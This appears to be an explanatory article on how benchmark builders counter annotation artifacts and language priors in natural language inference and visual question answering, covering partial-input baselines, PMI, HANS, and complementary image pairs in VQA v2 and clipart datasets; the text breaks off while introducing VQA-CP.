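# Building datasets that resist shortcuts: complementary examples, word bans and other collection protocols

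## How a dataset gives its answers away, and how this is measured

A benchmark is a set of test items with known answers that researchers use to measure how well AI models perform a task. Its scores are valid only if a model has to do the task to get the items right. In many language and vision benchmarks, a model can partly avoid doing the task. The people who wrote the items fell into habits, so the wording of a question, or of one sentence in a pair, often points to the answer, and models learn these patterns from the training data. Researchers call such a pattern an annotation artifact. A shortcut is any way of getting the right answer without using the ability being tested.

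Since about 2015, dataset builders have tried to keep shortcuts out by using many collection protocols, which are rules for how people write, pair and select items. Much of this work has focused on visual question answering and natural language inference.

### The two tasks and how crowdworkers wrote the items

In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a question in ordinary language about an image, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?" for a photograph of a pizza. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first large dataset of such free-form questions. Crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) wrote three questions about each of 204,721 photographs from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes.

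The workers looked at the photograph while they wrote their questions. Their instructions described a smart robot that already recognizes objects, places and facial expressions. The workers had to write a question that would stump this robot but that any person could answer from the picture, and the question had to require the image. Ten other workers then answered each question. A model's answer earns full credit if at least three of the ten gave the same one, and partial credit if only one or two did.

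Natural language inference (NLI) is a text-only task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first, the premise, entails the second, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". This pair comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. SNLI contains about 570,000 pairs, and about 2,500 crowdworkers contributed to it.

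Each SNLI worker read the caption of a photo, without seeing the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. The instructions gave an example for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field". The true sentence was "There are animals outdoors", the possible one was "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", and the false one was "The pets are sitting on a couch". A larger successor, the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI), used the same procedure but replaced the photo captions with text from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other sources.

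### Where the clues come from

A worker who has to write a false sentence about a caption can simply deny it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) gives the example of "A boy in a large pool", which becomes "Nobody is in a pool". Another quick method is to write that the people are asleep, which contradicts most captions because they usually describe people doing things. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) listed ten frequent words that most strongly mark a contradiction in SNLI. Four were universal negations or close to it ("Nobody", "no", "alone", "empty"), and three were forms of "sleep". "Nobody" occurred 52 times in their count, always in a contradiction. Poliak and colleagues point out that the procedure did not guide workers toward less obvious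 sentences or reward them for writing one.

Entailed and neutral hypotheses also follow patterns. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that workers wrote true sentences by making the premise vaguer. They changed a dog to an animal, a guitar to an instrument, and an exact number to "some" or "at least". For neutral sentences, they added a plausible detail, often an adjective such as "tall" or "sad", or a reason beginning with "because". These details make neutral sentences longer. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer.

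Some of these habits may have started with the instructions. The worked example about the dogs uses the words "animals" and "outdoors" and leaves out the number two. Its neutral sentence adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues found the same patterns throughout the corpus and concluded that the example had probably primed the writers. They inferred this from the resemblance and did not rerun the task with a different example, but the overlap in vocabulary is hard to explain by chance.

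A small workforce makes this problem worse because one person's style can appear in a large part of the data. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) added the identity of each item's writer to a model's input. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, and from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions of which one worker had written 24%. They also tested an OpenBookQA model on questions by writers absent from its training data, and accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with a random split of the same size.

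Much of the answer leakage in VQA arises because people looking at a picture ask about what is in it. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of "Is there a clock tower in the picture?", which workers asked only about pictures with clock towers. The answer to questions beginning "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time. For questions beginning "Do you see a...", answering "yes" without reading further scored 87%. "Tennis" was right for 41% of questions starting "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those starting "How many".

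The bias can also favor "no". The first VQA dataset had a second part made of clipart scenes. *Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015) found that always answering "no" scored 98% on this part's questions starting "Are there leaves on". Many scenes had trees in full leaf, but people mainly thought to ask about leaves when they were missing. A few regularities had simpler causes. For example, the answer to "Is it raining?" was always "no" because the clipart library contained no rain.

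A language prior is the tendency of a question's wording alone to predict its answer. It overlaps with annotation artifacts but also partly reflects facts about the world. Most bananas are yellow, so a person who answers "yellow" without looking is using real knowledge. Such knowledge affects the score on a vision benchmark in the same way as an artifact, because either can lead to a correct answer without the image.

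Replacing the crowdworkers with a language model does not remove the problem. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) tested NLI data written by language models. Classifiers trained only on SNLI's human-written hypotheses labelled 82% to 88% of GPT-4's hypotheses correctly, compared with 64% to 72% of SNLI's own. GPT-4's hypotheses seem to contain much the same clues to the label as the crowdworkers' hypotheses, and to contain them more consistently.

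### Testing a model on part of the input

Researchers measure how much a dataset gives away by withholding part of the input that the task requires. For NLI, they remove the premise from every pair, train a classifier on the remaining hypotheses and their labels, and test it on new hypotheses. If the hypotheses contained no clues to the label, this hypothesis-only model could do no better than always guessing the most common one. For VQA, they use a blind model, which gets the question without the image. Both are partial-input models.

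In 2018, two groups ran the hypothesis-only test on SNLI and MNLI in parallel. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier based on words and pairs of neighbouring words, while Poliak and colleagues used a small neural network. MNLI has one evaluation set from the same genres as its training data (matched) and one from different genres (mismatched).

| Percent correct | Most common label | fastText, hypothesis only | Neural network, hypothesis only |
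|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI, matched | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

A classifier could therefore solve about two thirds of SNLI without seeing the premise. MNLI, which draws on more varied sources, gave away less, but still a lot. These figures depend on the classifier. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa, a much stronger language model, on MNLI hypotheses alone and got 62.0% accuracy. A partial-input score is therefore a lower bound on what the data give away, and better models tend to raise it.

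Poliak and colleagues ran their network on ten NLI datasets, and on six it clearly beat always guessing the most common label. The gain was largest where people had written the hypotheses from scratch, as in SNLI. There was no gain on three of the five datasets in which people had only judged ready-made pairs. Clues can also come from sources other than free writing. In one dataset that programs had built by swapping words for paraphrases, the wrong swaps often produced ungrammatical sentences, and the network appears to have used bad grammar as a sign of non-entailment. In another, the hypotheses stated that some participant in an event was sentient, and the network had learned that experts, unlike campaigns, are sentient. That is knowledge about the world, so researchers should check the items before attributing a high partial-input score to the way people wrote them.

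Gururangan and colleagues tested whether full models, which get both sentences, use the same clues. They split the test sets into "easy" items, which fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" items, which it had got wrong. The best of three leading NLI models of the time scored 86.5% on all of SNLI, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On matched MNLI, the corresponding scores were 77.0%, 87.6% and 64.1%. Some of the gap may exist because the hard items are also harder in other ways, but its size suggests that the models relied heavily on the artifacts.

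Gururangan and colleagues advised caution about deleting the easy items, because deletion can create a new artifact. If the contradictions that contain "no" were removed, the word would occur mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and would then predict those labels instead. The easy items also contain inferences that a model ought to learn, such as that a dog is an animal. The problem is how the items are distributed over the labels, not any individual item.

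Agrawal and colleagues had published the blind comparison for VQA along with the dataset in 2015. Their best network scored 57.8% with the image, and a similar network trained on questions alone scored 50.4%. People scored 83.3% with the image and 40.8% without it. Without the image, the network therefore beat people by almost ten points, although people know far more about everyday objects and places than a network of 2015 did. Much of its advantage must have come from regularities in this particular dataset, including which answers its workers tended to give.

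Benchmark papers now routinely test models with the images removed, and current models often lose far more than in 2015, when the gap was about seven points. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) removed the images from its own benchmark and found that six open models lost 34 to 61 points on its basic questions. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without images or video on 522 tasks, three times each. The model passed 67 of them at least once but only four all three times, which looks like lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers. A little leakage remained. One question asked what had created the "muddy channel" that "rescue workers" were clearing, and the model inferred a flash flood from those words, then described uprooted trees it could not see.

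Builders have also extended the test to other parts of an item. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish benchmark, includes one run without the image and another without the question. In the second, the model gets only the image and, for multiple-choice items, the answer options. In NLI, *SEA-NLI* (2026) reports hypothesis-only scores of 21% to 29% on its dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing.

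The older and newer results are not fully comparable. The blind networks of 2015 and 2018 trained on the dataset being tested, so they could learn its writers' habits. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* withholds the image from an already trained model, which tests what the model can guess from general knowledge and may miss habits peculiar to the dataset. Results also depend on the prompt. *MIRAGE* (2026) asked GPT-5.1 visual questions without the images, both with no comment and with a note that the image was missing and a request to guess. Accuracy was lower with the request to guess on all three benchmarks in the comparison, so a blind test that asks for a guess can understate how much a dataset gives its answers away.

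### Which words give the label away

A partial-input score shows how much leaks but not through which words. To find those, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word occurs with a label than it would by chance:

PMI(word, label) = ln [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The numerator is the actual frequency of the combination. The denominator is the frequency it would have if word and label were independent. Dividing both by p(word) gives a form that is easier to read:

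PMI(word, label) = ln [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]

Here p(label | word) is the share of the word's occurrences that are in examples with that label. A PMI of zero means the word gives no information about the label. The label is more likely when the word is present if the PMI is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

In a sample of 8,500 MNLI items from the 2020 study of new protocols, "no" occurs 461 times in the hypotheses, and 407 of those occurrences are in contradictions, a share of 0.883. With three equally common labels, p(contradiction) is 0.333, so the PMI is ln(0.883/0.333), about 0.97. The highest possible value with three equal labels is ln 3, about 1.10, for a word that occurs only in contradictions. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever a hypothesis contains "no" would therefore be right about 88% of the time on those hypotheses.

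The published value for "no" is lower, 0.93, because the study smoothed its counts. Smoothing adds a constant to every count before PMI is calculated, which pulls the scores of rare words towards zero. Without it, a word that occurs once, in a contradiction, would get the maximum score by accident. In the same sample, "nothing" occurs 47 times, 43 of them in contradictions. Its raw PMI is about 1.01, higher than that of "no", but its smoothed PMI is only 0.72 because it occurs a tenth as often.

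PMI is calculated for one word at a time, and even the words most strongly associated with a label are fairly rare. Gururangan and colleagues took this rarity as a sign that workers used many different tricks. A list of high-PMI words therefore leaves out some of what a hypothesis-only model can use, such as sentence length.

### A shortcut that needs both sentences

Hypothesis-only models also can't detect clues that depend on both sentences. The best-known is word overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. Workers often produced a true sentence by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. If the labels are equally common, about 96% of such hypotheses are entailments.

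*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether models had learned to predict entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, although it contains the same words. A model that follows the rule gets the first pair right and the second wrong. Training on MNLI does little to correct this, because McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training items that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with another crude rule.

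HANS is a test set of 30,000 items built from sentence templates. Half are entailments, and all fit the overlap rule or one of two narrower versions of it. BERT, a leading language model of the time, scored 84% on MNLI after training on it. On the HANS items for plain word overlap, it scored 95% when entailment was the right answer and 16% when it was not. When the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", BERT got none right. Crowdworkers also found HANS difficult, with 76% correct, but they did equally well on entailments and non-entailments, so the overlap rule does not explain their mistakes.

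BERT is now an old and small model, but the study's evidence about training data is still useful. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI, about 8% of its size, and retrained BERT. It then scored close to 100% on HANS, so the earlier failure was not a limit of the model. In another run, they left out the passive examples that are entailments but kept the passive ones that are not. BERT scored 0% on the type they left out, probably because it had learned from this new imbalance that a passive premise means no entailment.

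### Why equal numbers of each answer are not enough

Making all answers equally common is not enough to stop a dataset from giving them away. In SNLI, every worker wrote one sentence for each label, so the labels were almost perfectly balanced, but a hypothesis-only model still got two thirds of them right.

Goyal and colleagues explain the problem in terms of entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The entropy of an answer A is H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), summed over the possible answers. It is 1 bit when "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and 0 when the answer is certain. Balancing the totals raises H(A). But a blind model still receives the question, so the relevant measure is the conditional entropy H(A|Q), the uncertainty that remains once the question is known. It is the average of the answer's entropy for each question, weighted by how often that question occurs.

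Take a dataset of four items, with two questions and two photographs for each. Here are two ways to fill in the answers:

| Question | Photograph | Balanced only in total | Balanced for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a clock tower? | first | yes | yes |
| Is there a clock tower? | second | yes | no |
| Is the man standing? | third | no | yes |
| Is the man standing? | fourth | no | no |
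| **H(A)** | | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| **H(A\|Q)** | | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| **Best blind score** | | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Both versions have two "yes" and two "no" answers, so a model that always answers "yes" gets half the items right in each. In the first version, a blind model that has learned which answer goes with which question gets every item right. In the second, the question doesn't help, so a model needs the photographs to get more than half right.

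The difference H(A) − H(A|Q) is the mutual information between question and answer, which equals the average PMI of the question–answer pairs in the dataset. Every pair that occurs has a PMI of log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit, in the first version and zero in the second. The same applies to NLI, with the hypothesis in place of the question and the label in place of the answer.

H(A|Q) is hard to estimate in real datasets because many questions occur only once, and a question with a single recorded answer looks perfectly predictable. Researchers therefore group questions by their opening words, as in the figures for "What sport is", or train a blind model and measure how far above chance it scores. Dataset builders can also raise H(A|Q) by pairing the same question with a second, similar image for which the answer is different. A blind model must give the same answer to both items in such a complementary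 pair, so it gets at least one wrong.

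## Clipart scenes edited until the answer flips

When VQA was new, complementary pairs were hard to make from photographs. To match a photograph of a woman on a couch, someone would have had to find or stage nearly the same photograph with her off the couch. Zhang and colleagues used clipart instead, because anyone with the right editor could rearrange the VQA dataset's 50,000 clipart scenes. The clipart library held 20 human figures with movable limbs and eight facial expressions, 31 animals and 99 objects. Each scene had an indoor or outdoor background.

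They kept only the yes/no questions, 36,717 of which had public answers. A question like "Is the man playing tennis?" specifies what a model must look for, and there is only one other answer that an edit to the scene could produce.

### What the workers did

Each worker saw a scene, a question about it and an instruction to change the answer from "yes" to "no" or the other way round. If the question was "Is a cloud covering the sun?" and the answer was "yes", the worker could drag the sun into open sky. The instructions asked for the smallest change that would do the job, and gave an order in which to try edits:

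1. Change people's facial expressions, flip objects or change poses.
2. Move objects.
3. Add or remove objects.

Zhang and colleagues wanted small changes because they teach a model which details matter, much as a picture book does by showing one fish next to two fish. The instruction probably also kept hurried workers from deleting whatever the question mentioned, which would have let a model answer many questions by checking which objects were present.

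The question also had to make sense for the edited scene. If the question was "Is the woman sitting on a couch?" and the answer was "yes", the worker could not change it to "no" by deleting the woman, because the question would then refer to someone who wasn't there. The worker had to make her stand up or seat her somewhere else in a realistic way. If the clipart library made a valid change impossible, the worker could click "Not possible". Zhang and colleagues warned that they would reject work with unrealistic scenes, unnecessary changes or answers that had not flipped.

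To check the new answers in the test set, they collected ten more answers for each edited scene, over 53,000 in all, and compared each scene's most common answer with the one the editor had intended.

To keep the balanced dataset about as large as the original, workers edited only about half of the original scenes. For the test set, they started from 6,000 scenes and gave up on 672 (11%). Their 5,328 edited scenes brought the balanced test set to 11,328 items. In 14.55% of these items (about 1,650, or 825 pairs), the most common answer did not match the intended one, because people disagreed or the edit had failed. That leaves around 4,500 sound pairs, so about three quarters of the attempts worked.

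### What a blind model can still score

A blind model, which sees only the question, gives the same answer for both scenes in a yes/no pair, so it gets exactly one right. However much it is trained on the questions, its accuracy on these pairs is 50% and its group score, the share of pairs with both answers right, is zero.

Not every test item belongs to a sound pair, though. Let p be the share of items that do. A blind model gets half of these right, and at best it gets all the others right:

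highest blind accuracy = p/2 + (1 − p) = 1 − p/2

In the balanced test set, 20.48% of the items have no opposite counterpart. These are the 14.55% above plus 5.93% whose scenes nobody could edit. A model that ignores the scene can therefore score at most 0.795/2 + 0.205, or about 60%, and only if it answers every unpaired question correctly. In the original test set, 92.65% of the items had no counterpart, so the same calculation gives a maximum of 96% or more.

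The 63.33% that Zhang and colleagues report for their blind model is consistent with the 60% ceiling because they used the VQA dataset's own score, which gives partial credit. Agrawal and colleagues average that credit over every way of leaving out one of the ten annotators, so an answer earns 0.3 points for each annotator who gave it, up to 1. If eight people say "yes" and two say "no", a model earns 1 point for "yes" and 0.6 for "no". If the annotators split eight to two on both scenes of a pair, in opposite directions, a blind model earns 1.6 points out of 2, although one of its answers is wrong by majority vote.

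Agrawal and colleagues found that 55.86% of the answers to yes/no questions about clipart scenes were "yes", yet always answering "yes" scored 68.67% on the original test set. A fairer comparison for the blind model's 63.33% is the 63.85% scored by always answering "no" on the balanced test. The blind model did slightly worse, so the questions gave it no usable information.

### What models scored on the pairs

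Zhang and colleagues compared the blind model with two models that also received information about the scene. One got a summary of the whole scene, including its objects, their positions, and the people's poses and expressions. The other picked out the one or two objects the question seemed to be about, such as the girl and the bike in "Is the girl walking the bike?", and got a detailed description of those. Neither model had to recognize anything in an image, because the clipart files list every object and its position.

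| Score in percent | Blind | Whole scene | Selected objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, trained on original data | 78.90 | 78.49 | 79.20 |
| Balanced test, trained on original data | 65.98 | 65.89 | 68.08 |
| Balanced test, trained on balanced data | 63.33 | 71.03 | 74.65 |
| Group score, trained on original data | 0 | 3.20 | 9.84 |
| Group score, trained on balanced data | 0 | 23.13 | 34.73 |

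On the original data, access to the scene barely improved accuracy. The better of the two models that saw the scene beat the blind model by 0.3 points, and the other scored below it. On the balanced data, the better model led the blind one by 11.3 points. The blind model's accuracy fell from 78.90% when trained and tested on the original data to 63.33% when trained and tested on the balanced data. Most of that drop came from the change of test, since the blind model trained on the original data scored 65.98% on the balanced test. Training on balanced data lowered the score by less than three more points.

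The training data mattered more for the models that received the scene as input. After training on the original data, the whole-scene model got both answers right in only 3.20% of pairs, so it must usually have given both scenes the same answer. Balanced training raised this to 23.13%. On the original test, however, balanced training lowered the selected-objects model's score from 79.20% to 72.80%. Some of that drop occurred because the model could no longer learn the language prior. Some may have come from the smaller variety of questions, since the balanced training set covers about half as many original scene–question combinations as the unbalanced one.

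The whole-scene model more likely distinguished the scenes in some pairs and gave the same answer for both in many others than guessed at random. Its score of 23.13% is close to the 25% of pairs that two independent coin tosses would get right, but coin tosses would not have beaten the blind model by almost eight points on single scenes. The other model's 34.73% is slightly better than chance, and matches the group score expected from independent answers that are each right 59% of the time.

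The group score also separated models better than the score on single scenes. Teney, Liu and van den Hengel (2016), in *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering*, tested a network that represents the scene as a graph of objects and the question as a graph of words. It raised the group score from 34.73% to 39.1%, but the score on single scenes only from 74.65% to 74.94%. Teney and colleagues considered the group score more meaningful because it excludes scenes on which the annotators disagreed and because a blind model scores zero on it.

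They also doubted that a model could learn everything it needed from about 20,000 questions, some as open as "Is this man hungry?", and argued that further progress would need outside sources of knowledge. Later vision-language models got much of that knowledge by training on huge collections of images and text.

### What the edits leave behind

Workers could not flip the answers to some questions because the clipart library was too small. Besides "Is it raining?", these included "Is the door open?", whose answer was always "no", and "Is it daytime?", whose answer was always "yes". The single-scene test still includes these items, without partners, as well as the pairs in which the flip failed. Only the group score excludes both, so it is safer to compare.

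Clipart is also a narrow test of vision. Because the objects are already listed, a high score would show that a model can relate a question to a scene, but not that it can find a bicycle in a photograph. Zhang and colleagues saw this as a trade-off. Workers could instead search for photographs with different answers to the same question, but the two images would differ in coarser ways that a model could detect more easily.

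The editing may also have introduced a new clue. Every successful edit reverses the answer, so if 55.86% of the original scenes have the answer "yes", then 55.86% of their edited versions have the answer "no". A model that could detect from a scene alone whether a worker had edited it could answer "yes" to every original and "no" to every edited scene, without using the question. It would get both answers right in about 56% of pairs, well above the 39.1% of the best model just described.

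A model that recognized edited scenes could do even better if it also used the question. On the original data, always answering "yes" to questions that begin "Is there a fire" scored 97%. Because editing a scene flips the correct answer, the model could answer "yes" for the original and "no" for the edited version, and would get nearly all such pairs right. It could exploit the language prior as fully as before, and doing so would raise its group score.

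The existence of this clue is inferred from how the pairs were made, and it depends on edited scenes being recognizable. They might be if moved figures end up in slightly odd places or an object is missing from its usual setting. Training a model on the scenes without the questions would have been a direct and easy test, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Teney and colleagues did this. Agrawal and colleagues had already tried an image-only model on photographs, where it scored 28.13%, slightly less than always answering "yes". The group scores are some evidence that models did not rely heavily on the clue in the clipart pairs, since a model that exploited it fully would have scored much higher than 39.1%.

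A related clue appears in *BiVLC* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that pairs real photographs with generated images. Each example starts from a photograph and two captions, one correct and one slightly altered, and an image generator draws the altered caption. A model has to match the two images to the two captions. Because the altered caption and its image are both synthetic, a model could try to match them by origin and ignore their content. Miranda and colleagues tested this and report that telling synthetic from natural material is not enough to do well.

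The difference in origin still affected the scores, but in the opposite direction. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) found that SigLIP 2, a model that rates how well images and captions match, tended to rate the generated images much higher, so it often assigned the photograph's caption to the generated image. The paper attributes this to generated images showing the described objects clearly, while objects in photographs are often hard to see. Both scenes in a clipart pair come from the same library, so a difference of this kind should be much smaller.

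### Image-editing models in place of clipart

Zhang and colleagues called such edits nearly impossible to make on real images. Image-editing models have since made them routine, and two benchmarks from 2026 show how far the method applies to real images.

Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, automated the whole procedure for multiple-choice questions about existing images. A vision-language model is given the image, the question and the four options, and picks a wrong option that a single local edit could make true. It then writes an instruction for an image editor. The instruction has to name the object, the change and everything that must stay the same. Another model checks the result and accepts it only if the answer has flipped and the rest of the scene is intact. If not, the first model rewrites the instruction. Of 5,079 candidates, 58.3%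 passed all the checks, compared with about 75% in the clipart test set. The comparison is rough because models did the checking here, while ten human annotators did it for the clipart.

Sun and colleagues tested recent large models on 594 of these pairs. The last column of the table is the product of the two accuracies, which is the expected group score if a model's errors on the two images were independent.

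| Model | Original images | Edited images | Both right | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 70.0 | 72.9 | 50.0 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 54.4 | 79.6 | 43.4 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3.8 (27B) | 72.1 | 79.3 | 57.6 | 57.1 |

The low group scores only weakly support Sun and colleagues' interpretation that the models rely on shortcuts and do not follow the visual evidence. A model that gave the same answer for both images would get one right and one wrong, which would lower its group score below the product of its accuracies. The actual scores are within about one point of that product. The models may still rely somewhat on the language prior, because pairs that are hard or easy as a whole raise the group score and could mask the effect. But ordinary mistakes on single images would be enough to explain the results.

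All three models scored higher on the edited images than on the originals, DeepSeek-V4.1 by 25 points. The edited images are likely to be easier. The instructions rule out changes that are tiny or leave two plausible answers, and the checking model probably discards changes that are hard for a model to see, but the original images were not filtered for how visible their answers are. The higher scores therefore need not mean that the models recognized the edits.

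Sun and colleagues also included a control that the clipart dataset lacked. They kept the two images but replaced the question with one unrelated to the edited part, so that a model would do badly if it had merely learned to change its answer whenever an image looked altered. The three models scored between 62% and 70%, higher than on the flipped pairs.

For *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) used an image generator to draw 80 lifelike scenes and then make single changes to them, such as turning a red tin blue, with about 22 edited versions per scene. One of them checked every attempt and rejected 511 of 2,287 (22.4%) because of unintended changes or a mismatch between image and caption. Some edits failed more often than average, including adding or removing an object (41%) and swapping the materials of two objects (35%). Discarding failed edits leaves a benchmark with fewer of the changes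 that are hard to draw, unless its builders make extra attempts at those.

The surviving edits change about 8% of the pixels on average, compared with about 97% in earlier benchmarks that take their two images from different scenes. Edits to pose, action or role change 21% to 31%, because the generator often redraws a larger area. In a separate check of 300 pairs, Delisle and Perona found unintended changes in 0.67%. The generator made both images of every pair, so a model cannot tell them apart by detecting which one is synthetic. It could still use any traces left by the second round of editing, as it might in the clipart scenes.

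## Pairs of similar photographs with different answers

In 2016, no program could edit a photograph convincingly on request, so Goyal and colleagues had workers search for existing photographs instead. For each question in the VQA dataset, workers looked for a second photograph that was similar to the first but gave the question a different answer. This worked for all kinds of questions, not just yes/no ones, because the second answer only had to differ from the first. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, became a standard benchmark.

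### Finding the second photograph

Suppose the original item is a photograph of a woman playing tennis, with the question "What is the woman doing?" and the answer "playing tennis". The procedure has four steps:

1. VGGNet, a neural network trained to recognize objects, processes every photograph. The values in its second-to-last layer form a list of numbers that summarizes what the picture shows.
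2. A program calculates the straight-line distance between this photograph's list and the lists of the others, and picks the 24 nearest. Most are likely to show tennis players or other people on a court.
3. A worker sees these 24 photographs, the question and the old answer. The worker must pick one for which the question makes sense and the answer is not "playing tennis". A man serving won't do, because the question assumes a woman. Another woman hitting a ball won't do either, because the answer would stay the same. A woman resting on a bench would meet both conditions.
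4. Ten new workers answer the question for the chosen photograph. Their most common answer, perhaps "sitting", becomes the correct one.

Both photographs then go into the dataset with the same question. If none of the 24 candidate photographs is suitable, the worker clicks "not possible" and the original item stays unpaired.

Choosing among near neighbours makes the two photographs in a pair hard to tell apart, especially for the many models of the time that represented images with VGGNet's output. Workers also tended to pick from the closest of the 24, choosing one of the five nearest in 43% of cases, compared with the 21% expected by chance.

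### What the search found and what it missed

The original dataset had about 614,000 questions. Workers marked about 135,000 of them (22%) "not possible" and found a second photograph for the other 479,000. With some extra test items, VQA v2 has about 1.1 million image–question pairs. For about 9% of questions, the majority answer among the ten new responses was the same as before, because people disagreed or the first worker had made a mistake. Roughly 30% of the original questions have no effective partner, so a blind model can score at most about 60% before partial credit, as in the clipart test.

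Goyal and colleagues measured the balance by calculating the entropy of the answers within each question type, meaning questions that start with the same words. The average entropy, weighted by how common each type is, rose by 56%. The split between "yes" and "no" answers became much more even. Among questions beginning "What sport", "baseball" slightly overtook "tennis", and less common answers such as "frisbee" and "skiing" became more common. But this measure is coarse because "What color is the banana?" and "What color is the car?" can belong to the same type, so the average can rise a lot while the answer to the banana question remains "yellow".

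Bananas are in fact one of Goyal and colleagues' examples of where the search fails. Workers often clicked "not possible" when a different answer was rare, or when the object was so small that similar photographs did not contain it. A simple calculation shows how quickly rarity defeats the search. Suppose that the question makes sense for *n* of the neighbours, and that each of these independently has a different answer with probability *r*. Then

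chance of finding a partner = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

| Share of photographs with a different answer (*r*) | Chance of a partner among 24 |
|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

The real chances are lower because photographs that look alike are more likely to share an answer, and the question may not make sense for all 24. If it makes sense for only five, the 92% falls to 41%. So the method works well only when the prior is weak, and the questions that a blind model can answer most reliably are the most likely to stay in the dataset without a partner.

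Showing workers more photographs would help somewhat, but it would make the task slower and more expensive. It would not help with the question "Is the woman flying?", since COCO may contain no photograph for which the answer is "yes".

Editing images can supply these rare answers. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) started from pictures of objects in their usual colors, had a model list likely colors for each object, and picked a new color from the five least likely. A program then changed the hue but kept the texture and shading, producing 575 images, such as a blue strawberry. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 of these images to study what happens inside a model when a picture conflicts with the model's remembered knowledge. But the edited images are far simpler than the photographs in VQA v2 because they start from single objects on a white background.

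### How the new pairs changed the scores

Goyal and colleagues tested a blind model, which received only the question, and three models that also received the image. The strongest, MCB, had won the 2016 VQA competition. They trained each model on the original data, on an equally large sample of the balanced data, and on the full balanced data, which is about twice as large.

| Percent correct | Original training, original test | Original training, balanced test | Balanced training (same size), balanced test | Balanced training (full), balanced test |
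|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind model | 48.2 | 41.4 | 41.5 | 43.0 |
| Simple image model | 54.4 | 47.6 | 49.2 | 51.6 |
| HieCoAtt | 57.1 | 50.3 | 51.9 | 54.6 |
| MCB | 60.4 | 54.2 | 56.1 | 59.1 |

All four models lost between six and seven points when only the test changed. Retraining on balanced data of the same size raised MCB's score by 1.9 points but barely changed the blind model's, which is consistent with the balanced data teaching MCB to use the image more. Doubling the training data added another three points, so most of MCB's recovery came from more data rather than from balancing.

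Balancing the data mattered most for yes/no questions. MCB's accuracy on these fell from 81.2% to 70.4% on the new test, and training on a balanced set of the same size raised it to 74.9%. On questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor a number, the same change in training data lowered its accuracy from 47.9% to 47.4%. These answers are spread over thousands of words, so seeing one extra answer per question may teach a model little about them.

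Results on whole pairs were much worse than the accuracies suggest. HieCoAtt's group score was 13.5% after training on the original data and 17.7% after training on the balanced data. If its errors had been independent, an accuracy of about 50% on single items would have produced a group score of about 25%. This comparison is rough because the single-item score includes partial credit and questions without partners, but the shortfall is consistent with a model that often ignores the image. HieCoAtt gave the same answer for both photographs in 59.9% of pairs when trained on the original data and 49.4% when trained on the balanced data.

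HieCoAtt gave different answers for the two photographs in 40.1% of pairs before balanced training and 50.6% after. If nearly all the pairs in which it got both answers right were among these, it was right on both photographs in about a third of them each time (34% and 35%). Balanced training seems to have made the model change its answer more often without making it much better at choosing the new one.

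### Changing the priors between training and test

Learning priors still helps models on VQA v2, because its training and test items have similar answer distributions. If "white" is the most common answer to a type of question in training, it is probably also the best guess in the test. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) rearranged the existing items so that this guess would fail. They named the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors", and made one version from each VQA dataset.

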